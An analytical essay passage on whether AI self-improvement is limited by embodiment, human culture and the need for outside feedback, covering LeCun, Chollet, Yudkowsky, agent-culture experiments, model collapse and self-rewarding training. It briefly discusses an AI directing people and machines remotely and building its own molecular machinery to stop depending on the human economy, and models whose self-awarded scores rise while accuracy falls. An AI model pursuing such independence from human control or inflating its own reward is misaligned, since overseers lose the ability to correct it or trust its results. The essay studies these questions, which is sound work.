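The child's lead in data has almost disappeared, mostly because LeCun cut the rate per nerve fibre by a factor of ten. Larger training sets and a higher count of bytes per token account for the rest of the change. The lower rate is probably more accurate, since *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 10 million bits per second for a retina with a million output cells, which is 10 bits, or slightly more than one byte, per second per cell. On the 2026 figures, a model trained on about 30 per cent more text would have received more data than the child.

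Counting bytes is a poor way to compare text and vision. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman objects that language is highly compressed, so a byte of text may hold much more knowledge than a byte of vision. Vision is also more repetitive than text, because each moment looks mostly like the last. LeCun answers that language only approximates what we perceive and imagine, and that most of our knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the physical world. That may be true, but it is a claim about what text leaves out, and byte counts don't support it.

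People act on far less information than they receive. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people handle roughly 10 bits per second whether they are typing, moving, perceiving or remembering. They count only information that changes the outcome of the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. The figure is contested, and it measures what people do rather than what they learn, so we can't use it to work out how much of a child's visual data is wasted. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* also suggests a reading that favours Brooks and Chollet, in which a person may need to supply so little information because the body, its lower-level reflexes and the surroundings handle the rest.

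Blindness is a bigger problem for LeCun's comparison. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such comparisons should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images in the models' training data. A child who is blind from birth receives almost none of LeCun's 110 trillion bytes and can still grow up to be a mathematician. Blind children do have touch, hearing and a body to move, so their example doesn't refute the embodiment argument. But those senses carry much less data. One set of estimates in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* puts vision at 10 million bits per second, touch at 1 million and hearing at 100,000. So a body's main contribution to intelligence can't be a large volume of visual data.

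### How much experience, and how fast

Yudkowsky argues that even if a mind needs sensory experience, it may not need much, or may get it quickly. He imagines an AI that "takes three days to learn to use an octopus body" and considers the delay unimportant.

Some skills seem to need little sensory experience. Scientific American reports an experiment in which researchers trained a basic AI model on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera that a child called Sam wore on his head at times between the ages of six and 25 months. The model learned to match certain nouns to the right images, although 61 hours is only about 0.4 per cent of the waking hours in LeCun's calculation. The model had no body and never acted on anything, but it may have benefited from Sam's body, because he chose what the camera saw by turning his head. Matching nouns to pictures is a small part of what a toddler learns.

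Machines need far more experience than a human would to learn other skills, but they can still learn them quickly. The Go program AlphaGo Zero went from nothing to well beyond human level in three days of playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero trained on some 40 million games. If each game took an hour, a person playing eight hours a day would need more than 13,000 years to play that many.

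Go is an unusually favourable case for simulation because a computer can reproduce the game exactly. A simulated kitchen is only an approximation, and a robot that trains in one may learn to rely on errors in how the simulator models friction or folding cloth. Simulation is still a strong reply to the claim that a mind needs a physical body to become intelligent at all. LeCun accepts this reply in principle, and told Fridman that intelligence needs "some grounding in some reality" but that this reality could be simulated.

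Recordings of the real world are another source, and they are plentiful. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every 30 minutes. V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta that he often cites, trained on a million hours of video, roughly 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The training procedure hides parts of a video and has the model predict an abstract summary of what is missing rather than every pixel. The model can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact path of each droplet in a splash.

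According to the abstract that Language Log reproduces, the V-JEPA 2 team then adds a small amount of data from moving robots so the model can plan actions as well as predict events. LeCun's Brown lecture includes robots that plan with it, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he said AMI's video models can spot impossible events on screen. If so, a system can learn some physical common sense from video alone. A robot would need far more than that to run a household, and LeCun told the same audience that domestic robots still don't exist.

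A shortage of things to watch therefore can't fully explain the shortage of capable robots. Robots may need to touch and move things themselves, or they may need better hands. LeCun mostly blames the learning methods. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He had worked on prediction from video for at least ten years before the approach succeeded with text, and he found video much harder.

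If LeCun's diagnosis is right, it weakens the case that embodiment is a barrier to self-improvement. A better learning method is software, so people could invent one at a keyboard, and an AI that was good at AI research might do the same without ever having handled a physical object. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass humans.

### Whether AI research needs a body

An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, writes code, starts a training run on computers that may be hundreds of miles away, and studies the results on a screen. The researcher needs eyes and fingers only because people have no other way to use a computer. An agent, which is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can read the same files and issue the same commands as text.

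In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni argued that even researchers who want to study complete agents in real environments don't need robots, because operating systems and databases are also real environments, and cheaper to experiment in. An agent in such an environment can perceive, act, and observe the consequences of its actions, so it has much of what Brooks wanted from a body.

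Chollet's principle that mind, senses and surroundings evolve together may be correct and still not rule out rapid self-improvement, because the "body" of a software agent doing AI research is mostly software. Its senses are programs that read files and measure results, and its hands are a code editor and a command line. An AI could help improve all of these.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains are sped up a thousandfold in a virtual world where they have computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. Because they would have to wait for their computers, he guesses that their progress might become 50 times faster rather than 1,000. This thought experiment makes it plausible that a mind already able to do AI research could continue doing it without a body. It can't show that an AI could reach that level without one, because the imaginary researchers start with human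 minds, which formed in human bodies.

Self-improvement also depends on the physical world in other ways. Somebody has to make chips, build data centres, supply them with power and replace parts that fail. Robotics research eventually requires trials with real robots, since success in a simulator may not carry over. Laboratory science matters when the next improvement depends on a new material or manufacturing process. LeCun describes how a scientist can use a predictive model to run a virtual experiment first, but the scientist then has to check the result in the real world.

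An AI without a body could still direct this work by sending instructions to people or controlling machines remotely, like the people at Yudkowsky's octopus console. It would then not need hands of its own, but chemical reactions and pouring the concrete for a new data centre would take as long as before. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to design proteins to order could build its own molecular machinery and stop depending on most of the human economy. Even then, somebody or something would have to make and test the first proteins.

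Embodiment therefore limits some kinds of self-improvement much more than others. An AI that improves learning methods and code on existing computers needs almost no contact with the physical world beyond electricity and maintenance. An AI that needs new chips has to wait for factories to make them, however well it thinks, unless better software can deliver the same gains on its existing chips.

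## Culture and civilisation as the source of intelligence

Chollet argues that a mind needs a culture as well as a body. He holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". A physicist, for example, starts from results that took centuries to collect, writes new ideas in notation that other people invented, and checks them on a computer that other people built. Crivello's blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a reply to Chollet, quotes a passage in which Chollet suggests that a scientist's own thinking may matter little more to a breakthrough than a single transistor does to a chip.

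Chollet supports the claim by observing that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence, that people with very high IQs don't gain power to match, and that no single brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself.

### Children who grow up without people

Chollet writes that feral children, who grow up in the wild from their earliest years, "become effectively animals" and can no longer learn language or human behaviour when they return. He admits that the evidence is scarce. It is also hard to interpret, because children who survive without human care have usually suffered hunger and neglect, and some may already have had a disability when their families abandoned them. Still, few people doubt that children need to hear a language to learn one.

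In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky disputes the conclusion drawn from this. He argues that there was no more selection pressure for a brain that could develop without other people than for vision that could develop without light. Vision's need for light doesn't mean that light contains the knowledge of how to see. Likewise, a feral child's failure doesn't show how much of our intelligence culture contains, or whether genes could have held it instead. He adds that engineers can use materials and designs that evolution didn't, since people build skyscrapers and cars but no animal has steel bones or wheels.

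This is a good objection to the inference, but vision is an imperfect comparison because some of what culture gives us is information that no brain comes with. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, note that many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many", and that people seem to have invented the wheel only once. Schoolchildren now use fractions and decimals to solve problems that the cleverest people in earlier societies could not have solved. No child would rediscover all of this alone, so Chollet is right that people depend on culture for content as well as for stimulation.

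But unlike a feral child, a language model learns from human culture, because it trains on far more human writing than any person could read. Feral children would be better evidence against an AI that had to start from nothing, and even then the argument wouldn't hold for every subject, since AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games.

### People with very high IQs

Chollet argues that if the brain were the deciding factor, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". He says they don't, and attributes this to their circumstances. Scott Aaronson, quoted by Yudkowsky, answered "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" All three solved problems that had defeated everyone else, though none took over the world.

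Yudkowsky's main objection is that people differ too little for the comparison to show much. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and it couldn't have contained much complex machinery that theirs lack. Suppose a mental ability needs ten genes, each of which half the population carries. Only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the separate parts. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and people differ mainly in smaller ways. The range of human IQ shows only the effects of these small differences. Yudkowsky points out that the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets wouldn't have been a good reason to think that no human could walk on the Moon.

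Chollet could answer that humans outdo chimpanzees mainly because of culture, which would make the Moon landing an achievement of civilisation rather than of better brains.

### What the "collective brain" research measures

Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows as each generation adds to what it learned from the last. Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, call a population that pools its knowledge in this way a "collective brain". They argue that the collective brain, rather than raw brainpower, makes humans clever.

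One of Henrich's mathematical models shows how the size of a group could affect its skills even if everyone is equally able to learn. As *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* describes it, skill varies more in a large population. Some learners do better than the average, others copy them, and the group's skill level rises. A small population has fewer such learners and tends to lose skills over time.

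Much of the evidence from real societies comes from patent counts. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that patents per person in American counties doubled in the two decades after a railway arrived. After a 1924 law restricted immigration from Eastern and Southern Europe, patenting fell by two thirds in the 36 fields to which Eastern Europeans had contributed, and native-born Americans patented 62 per cent less. These figures are suggestive, but a railway also brings customers and investors, so better access to ideas may explain only part of the rise in those counties.

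Laboratory experiments isolate the effect better. In one set, participants learned from the previous "generation" of participants how to tie climbing knots or edit photographs, and some had more teachers than others. By the last generation, the worst performer among those with more teachers was better than the best performer among those with fewer.

More connection isn't always better. If everyone copies the leading solution, nobody develops an alternative that starts more slowly but might have overtaken it. Henrich and Muthukrishna's example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 but almost vanished after the cheaper Model T arrived. More people don't always help much either. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that cultural complexity tends to grow with the logarithm of population, so each tenfold increase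 in people adds about the same amount. It also notes that music and language don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations.

These findings support Chollet's view of gifted people. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that for an innovator, "it's better to be social rather than smart". Crivello objects that individuals advance civilisation, and asks why Einstein, a patent clerk, discovered special relativity when many professors had more time and better company. He also cites Newton, who worked on calculus in the countryside during a plague. But Henrich and Muthukrishna list calculus and relative time among the ideas that more than one person reached independently. That makes any one genius less necessary, although Leibniz, who also invented calculus, was not an average person who happened to be in the right place.

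However, all these studies compare groups of people whose brains are nearly the same. A factor that barely varies can't explain much of the difference between groups, however important it is, so we can't infer from them what a much better brain would do. That requires comparing species, and Henrich and Muthukrishna's own account of human evolution gives the brain a large role. Our ancestors gained about 56 billion neurons over some two million years, and they argue that natural selection favoured this growth because it helped people learn from one another. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by language and tools but still doesn't learn algebra. Feral children, who have human brains but grow up without culture, also learn little.

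Chollet can point out that human brains stopped growing roughly 200,000 years ago, and that almost everything we call civilisation came later. Culture can evidently advance very far while the brain stays the same. But the brain had to change before such a culture was possible, so it would be rash to assume that further improvement in brains would make little difference.

### Whether one mind can design a greater one

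Chollet's third observation is that "out of billions of human brains that have come and gone", none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He calls this a purely empirical statement and concludes from it that only civilisation as a whole can create superhuman AI, and that such an AI couldn't design an intelligence greater than its own either.

Crivello replies that everything is unprecedented until somebody does it. Counting billions of failures is also a problem because nearly all of those people lived before computers existed and never tried to build an AI. By Chollet's own reasoning, they lacked the surroundings that the task requires, so their failure is weak evidence of what a brain could do in the right surroundings.

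The step from people to AI is weaker still, because the AI is assumed to be more intelligent than a person. Yudkowsky thinks the argument needs the general premise that no single system can get much further on a problem than civilisation has got after working hard on it. This premise is false for chess, since IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is different. He might say that Deep Blue only played chess, while people did all the work of improving it.

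Yudkowsky also cites Kasparov's 1999 game against "the World", thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, guided by four chess masters, and then voted. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky concludes that defeating a thousand brains working in parallel doesn't take a thousand times the processing power of one brain. He suspects that people combine badly because speech connects them so slowly.

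One game is limited evidence because it doesn't show how often Kasparov would have won. Voting is also a poor way to pool knowledge when most of the voters are much weaker than the best, and laboratories don't choose their experiments that way. Kasparov had studied other people's games since childhood, so he too drew a good deal on chess culture. The game is reasonable evidence that adding people can help very little, but it doesn't show that a talented individual could do without the civilisation that trained him. The same is true of Crivello's example of 1.2 million people who jointly played Pokémon online and took 394 hours to complete a game that a child can finish in about 25.

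A successful AI wouldn't remain a single mind for long. Crivello observes that once people have built one, they can "flip a switch, and get a million more of it". Yudkowsky likewise sees no practical difference between one agent and a hundred that act together coherently. It is more relevant to compare human civilisation with a large population of AIs that have their own tools and records and can learn from each other than to compare a lone AI with a lone human, as Chollet does.

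### Whether copies of an AI can form a culture

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, agree with Chollet that intelligence is social but draw a nearly opposite conclusion. They argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, but the system he served was in effect more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. They describe language models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". "Cultural ratchet" is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for the way knowledge builds up without anyone having to reinvent it all.

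They use "explosion" to mean a large rise in what a society can do. They don't estimate its speed or argue that the gains would accelerate, so their essay is not evidence for an intelligence explosion in the stricter sense. But it shows that someone can accept Chollet's premise without expecting slow progress.

If good reasoning needs several points of view, a single model may be able to supply them. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, examines two models that reason at length before they answer. In their reasoning, these models ask for opinions, give opinions and disagree more than ordinary versions do, and a statistical analysis links this behaviour to their greater accuracy. Evans and colleagues add that they tested the link by deliberately amplifying the internal conversation.

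Evans and colleagues also mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of agent societies. *Autoreflection* (2026) cautions that humans may be posing as agents on such platforms. Controlled experiments are more informative. To count as a culture in the relevant sense, a group of agents should discover more together than its members would alone, and pass on what it learns so that newcomers can add to it.

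The best evidence of joint discovery comes from Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They gave teams of identical agents a shared workspace and a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Teams of five solved the games in 8 per cent of trials. The chance that at least one of five separate agents would succeed was 2.2 per cent, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team. In one game, 64 solo attempts all failed, while teams of five succeeded 65 per cent of the time. In another task, four agents spent four days shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. Their version was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best known human version. However, the agents had detailed instructions on how to share results and keep their approaches distinct. Park and colleagues also found that communication could be worse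 than independent work when agents had little computing power or no clear measure of progress.

Larger teams can do worse than smaller ones. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared one team of 100 agents with ten separate teams of ten on four tasks. The best small team beat the large team on all four, by 8 to 30 per cent, and the large team's score fell on every task when it grew from 64 agents to 100. Agents exchange text much faster than people talk, so slow speech can't be the only reason that large groups waste their members' talent.

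Part of the small teams' advantage is that they get several chances. If the scores of separate teams follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* teams will score roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when *N* is large, whereas a single team can expect only its own mean. But sharing also helped directly. On a task in machine learning, one team of ten averaged 79.0 points, and the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1.

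Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, got a less encouraging result with agents that each pursued their own reward. The agents could copy each other's "skill files" (written instructions for a task), revise them, and let others copy the new version. By the end, 83 per cent of the skills in use among agents running GPT-OSS-120B had been through this process. Yet the groups did not clearly outperform independent learners that used the same amount of computation. On average, the skills of the five agents in a group also came from just one original discovery, compared with nearly five when agents worked alone. Jha and colleagues used fairly cheap models, and better ones may do better.

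Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues tested 13 models, including some of the strongest, in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026). Five copies of a model each had to work out hidden mathematical functions from a few measurements, with access to a message board that nobody told them to use. Many models posted messages, but only three gained much. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained the most, going from 0.629 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the run that Eichhorn and colleagues describe in detail, its agents agreed on who would measure what before they had used up their measurements. Some capable models hardly communicated, so this skill doesn't come automatically with general ability.

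As for passing knowledge on, Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight "lives" in a world and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. With most of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives. Length wasn't the problem, because the designers could state all the rules in 300 characters. Liu then varied what the agents could see. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten worlds where it lost most:

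| What each new agent receives | Average score in lives 5 to 8 (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| No handover: one agent plays every life | 4.24 |

Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. If a clue makes sense only after several lives, it drops out of the notes before anyone understands it. When the next agent received the full record, nothing was lost. People can't hand over their experience like this, and Yudkowsky complains that every newborn human has to start from scratch instead of "copying and pasting the knowledge". Liu's worlds are small, though, and the full record of a long research project might be too long for an agent to read at once.

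Agents that do AI research can also share work in ways that people can't. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents working to improve a language model. For almost 16 hours they read each other's files but wrote no notes for their teammates. After the operator told them that the team's result was what counted, they began to share without further prompting. One agent averaged two teammates' trained models into a single better one. Of the 32 versions the team evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents. But sharing may sometimes only save time. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), two agents with a common memory progressed faster than two without one, though the isolated agents could still find strong programs eventually.

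The agents in these studies all draw on human culture, since they learned from human text and people set their tasks. They can still form a culture of their own if they add to what they inherit and keep the additions, because every human generation also starts with what earlier ones left behind. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented new languages and taught some of them to new agents, including agents that could not have constructed these languages alone. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) found that three agents with no memory between turns could maintain a shared store of text even though its contents steadily decayed. But in the simulated societies of *TerraLingua* (2026), culture accumulated only when conditions such as scarcity and shared artefacts reinforced one another. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped developing.

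A population of copies may also lack the variety that Henrich and Muthukrishna consider essential. Eichhorn and colleagues suggest that shared training may help copies coordinate, but it could also lead them all to miss the same idea. The experiments are short. Those of Park and colleagues lasted days at most, and every run in Eichhorn and colleagues' study started afresh. Even the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem worked on that alone, rather than building up a body of knowledge over generations.

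Nobody has yet shown that an AI culture can keep growing for long without people. But Chollet's argument requires culture to be slow, and human culture is slow partly because people take decades to educate and forget much of what they learn. Agents that can copy a complete record in seconds don't have these limits, though they still need a way to tell which discoveries are worth keeping. In the experiments where teams did best, they could judge this from an automatic score or a game's response, which sharing notes could not have replaced.

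## Whether self-improvement needs information from outside

The scores and game responses that guided those teams of agents are outside signals, meaning information a learning system gets from something other than itself. Measurements and proof checkers also supply such signals. The most technical version of the argument that a mind depends on its surroundings holds that a system without outside signals, learning only from its own output, gains no new information about the world, so it either stalls or drifts away from the truth. On this view, an AI could improve itself only as fast as it can check its ideas against the world.

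### Training on your own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that trains its successor on text it has written itself. Call the first model's probabilities Q and the successor's R. Standard training penalises the successor for giving low probability to the text it sees, and the average penalty is

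H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) depends only on how varied the first model's text is, and D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the first model's. Training can reduce only D, which reaches its minimum of zero when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If the successor differs from the first model, nothing in the procedure makes the difference an improvement.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality leads to a similar conclusion. If a system works out Y from its data D, and has nothing else that bears on some fact M about the world, then

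I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D),

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. A model with no data on yesterday's rainfall in Oslo can't discover it by writing a million essays about Oslo.

Real copies aren't exact, because the successor learns from only a limited sample. Suppose a model has learned from 100 sentences. Eighty are about football, and each of the other 20 is about a different rare topic. The model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new sentences at random. The next model learns only from those, writes 100 more, and so on. A topic with a 1 per cent share has a 0.99^100 chance, or about 37 per cent, of not appearing in 100 sentences, so the first round loses about seven of the 20 rare topics.

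| Rounds of self-training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare topics left, on average | 20 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

A lost topic never returns, because no later model is trained on it. Rare topics still make up 20 per cent of the sentences on average, but fewer and fewer topics share that 20 per cent. Someone who checked only the total wouldn't notice the loss.

Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ, and show that each round removes an average of 1/N of the remaining diversity, where N is the number of samples. Half the diversity is gone after 69 rounds with 100 samples, or after about 693,000 rounds with a million. If the process never stops, only one topic eventually remains. The chance that a given topic is the one that remains equals its original share, so football has an 80 per cent chance and each rare topic has a 1 per cent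 chance.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process "model collapse". They trained OPT-125m, a language model small for its time, on Wikipedia articles. The model then continued each passage to produce an artificial version of the whole training set, and they trained the next generation on that. They scored each generation by its perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

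With no original data after the first generation, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, the damage was minor. The model had scored 115 before it was trained on any of the articles, so even the later generations kept much of what the first had learned. But they also began to generate text that the original model would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translation into more than 100 languages.

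In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the old data is kept. They trained series of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, errors rose with every generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. With models that generate faces, keeping the old data only slowed the decline.

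A simplified linear model explains the difference. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so 100 rounds add 100 times as much as one. If data accumulate, the *i*-th round adds only about 1/*i*² as much as the first, so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the stabilising data had to come from outside the loop but did not have to come from people.

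Later work has made collapse look much less inevitable. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, one team called this collapse and another cited it as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many alarming results assume developers delete all their data after each round, which companies don't do. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) offers a way to forecast that loss.

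*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) covers networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, if that other model learns only from stable sources. Errors spread when a source further up the chain is unstable.

Zenil and colleagues calculate how little outside data could be enough. If α is the outside share of the training mix in each round, the fraction of the original error that remains is the product of the (1 − α) terms so far. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a tenth of the error is left after nine rounds, and it keeps shrinking towards zero even as the outside share does too. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

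This corrects the stronger claim that the share of outside data must always stay above some minimum. But the model is very simple, and nobody has established how much outside data a real self-improving system would need.

An outside verifier can also take the place of fresh data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on 500 images of handwritten digits. They then trained it for 40 rounds on its own images, using only those the verifier accepted. Its digits ended up looking about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, its digits deteriorated badly.

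The verifier also limits how much the model can improve. Yi and colleagues prove, for a linear model, that repeated training pulls the system towards the verifier's judgments. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. Still, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a checked selection of AI-written data did better than models trained on the unchecked data, and sometimes better than models trained on the full human-written set.

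### Models that mark their own work

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This isn't imitation, so the proof that a model's best successor is a copy of itself doesn't apply. But if the model sets its own rewards, it again has no outside signal.

A common way to do this is majority voting, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. If the model gets a problem right 60 per cent of the time, the vote is nearly always right, and training can push its success rate towards 100 per cent. But if it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, training makes the wrong answer more common. Voting can therefore make a model more reliable on problems it usually gets right, but the gains stop once it gets those problems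 right nearly every time.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares this method with training on true answers. Early in training, voting did as well or better on three benchmarks. With more training, the model's self-awarded score kept rising while its accuracy fell, at every setting the researchers tried. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), problems can affect one another during such training, and in extreme cases the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) presents a more favorable view of when voting can replace true answers, suggesting that wrong votes matter less if their effects across a batch of problems have no common direction.

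A model can also set its own problems. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), one part of the system wrote short Python programs and another predicted what they would print. In some versions, a check ran the code to decide which examples entered the training data. Removing this check caused irreversible collapse with every reward design the researchers tried. If the solver still graded itself, giving the problem-writer access to true answers made the collapse faster.

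Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey 1,250 papers and rank signals by reliability. Proof checkers rank highest, followed by running the code, AI judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. They find that systems with more reliable signals have improved more, though they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. In one experiment they describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change fell by 55 per cent, but a single outside check in the third round increased it again.

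But an outside signal isn't always enough, because the training process itself can be unstable. Chen and colleagues also describe models whose success at coding rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though every reward came from real tests.

The theoretical results in the survey don't rule out closed systems. Tom Schaul argues that a closed system could master any capability if it had informative feedback that matched the goal, broad enough experience, and enough capacity. Such feedback is hard to get without an outside source. Another result is that a finite number of internal changes can't move a system into a higher class of computation. This probably matters little in practice, since there is no good evidence that human brains belong to a higher class than computers do.

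### Why Go and mathematics are different

AlphaGo Zero's three days of self-play seem to contradict the argument, and MIRI cites them against Chollet in its reply. Less than two years earlier, the original AlphaGo had started from a large collection of human games.

But AlphaGo Zero did have an outside signal, because the rules of Go determined who won each game. In each position, the program predicted good moves and then searched ahead, which usually found something better than its first prediction. Training moved its predictions towards the moves that the search had found, and its estimates of who was winning towards the actual results. Better predictions then improved the next search. Applying the rules gave the correct result of every game and took almost no computation, so the program could play huge numbers of games without waiting for people to judge them. It also could not change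 the rules to raise its score.

In the sense of the data-processing inequality, AlphaGo Zero gained no information beyond what it was given. The rules of Go already determine the best moves, just as a large number already determines its factors, and the hard part is working them out. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a fact that is present in the data but takes time to find. Suppose a file records which of eight boxes contains a coin. The file as a whole provides the three bits of information needed to find it. A program that has time to read only *b* of the eight entries gets, on average,

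log₂ 8 − ((8 − b)/8) × log₂(8 − b)

bits. That is two bits after four entries, and all three after seven. The file hasn't changed, but more computation has made more of it usable. The theorem therefore allows a system to improve enormously by thinking, as long as the answers follow from what it already has.

Yudkowsky asks why an "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake human reasoning and science in the same way. He notes that human civilisation taught itself by a kind of self-play, since "we didn't learn from aliens". This is a good reply to the claim that an AI needs a more intelligent teacher. But civilisation did get outside signals, because crops failed, bridges fell down, and eclipses confirmed or contradicted astronomers' predictions. These signals often took a lot of time and resources to get, so the example doesn't show that an AI could learn the same lessons in three days.

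Mathematics is far broader than Go, and formal proofs can be checked just as strictly. In a formal language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and a program checks each one. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

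By September 2026, AI had gone well beyond competition problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, in 88 hours, equivalent to about 100 years of work by a single agent. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

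The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had an outside hint about where to look, as well as a way to check what they found.

Navier–Stokes was one of many recent AI successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder from early December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four. Counterexamples, which are often easier to check than long proofs, made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

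These results are strong evidence that AI can go far beyond existing human knowledge without collecting new data about the physical world. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because theorems follow from axioms. But a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving or how well the equations describe real water.

### Learning from the world

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, accept that AI must learn from the world but still expect it to become superhuman. They argue that useful human data is running out, and that systems which only imitate people can't discover what people don't yet know.

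Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in human feedback. If an expert grades an agent's plan before anyone tries it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They therefore want "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of an action. A tutor could learn from its students' exam results, and an agent that designs materials could learn from their measured strength.

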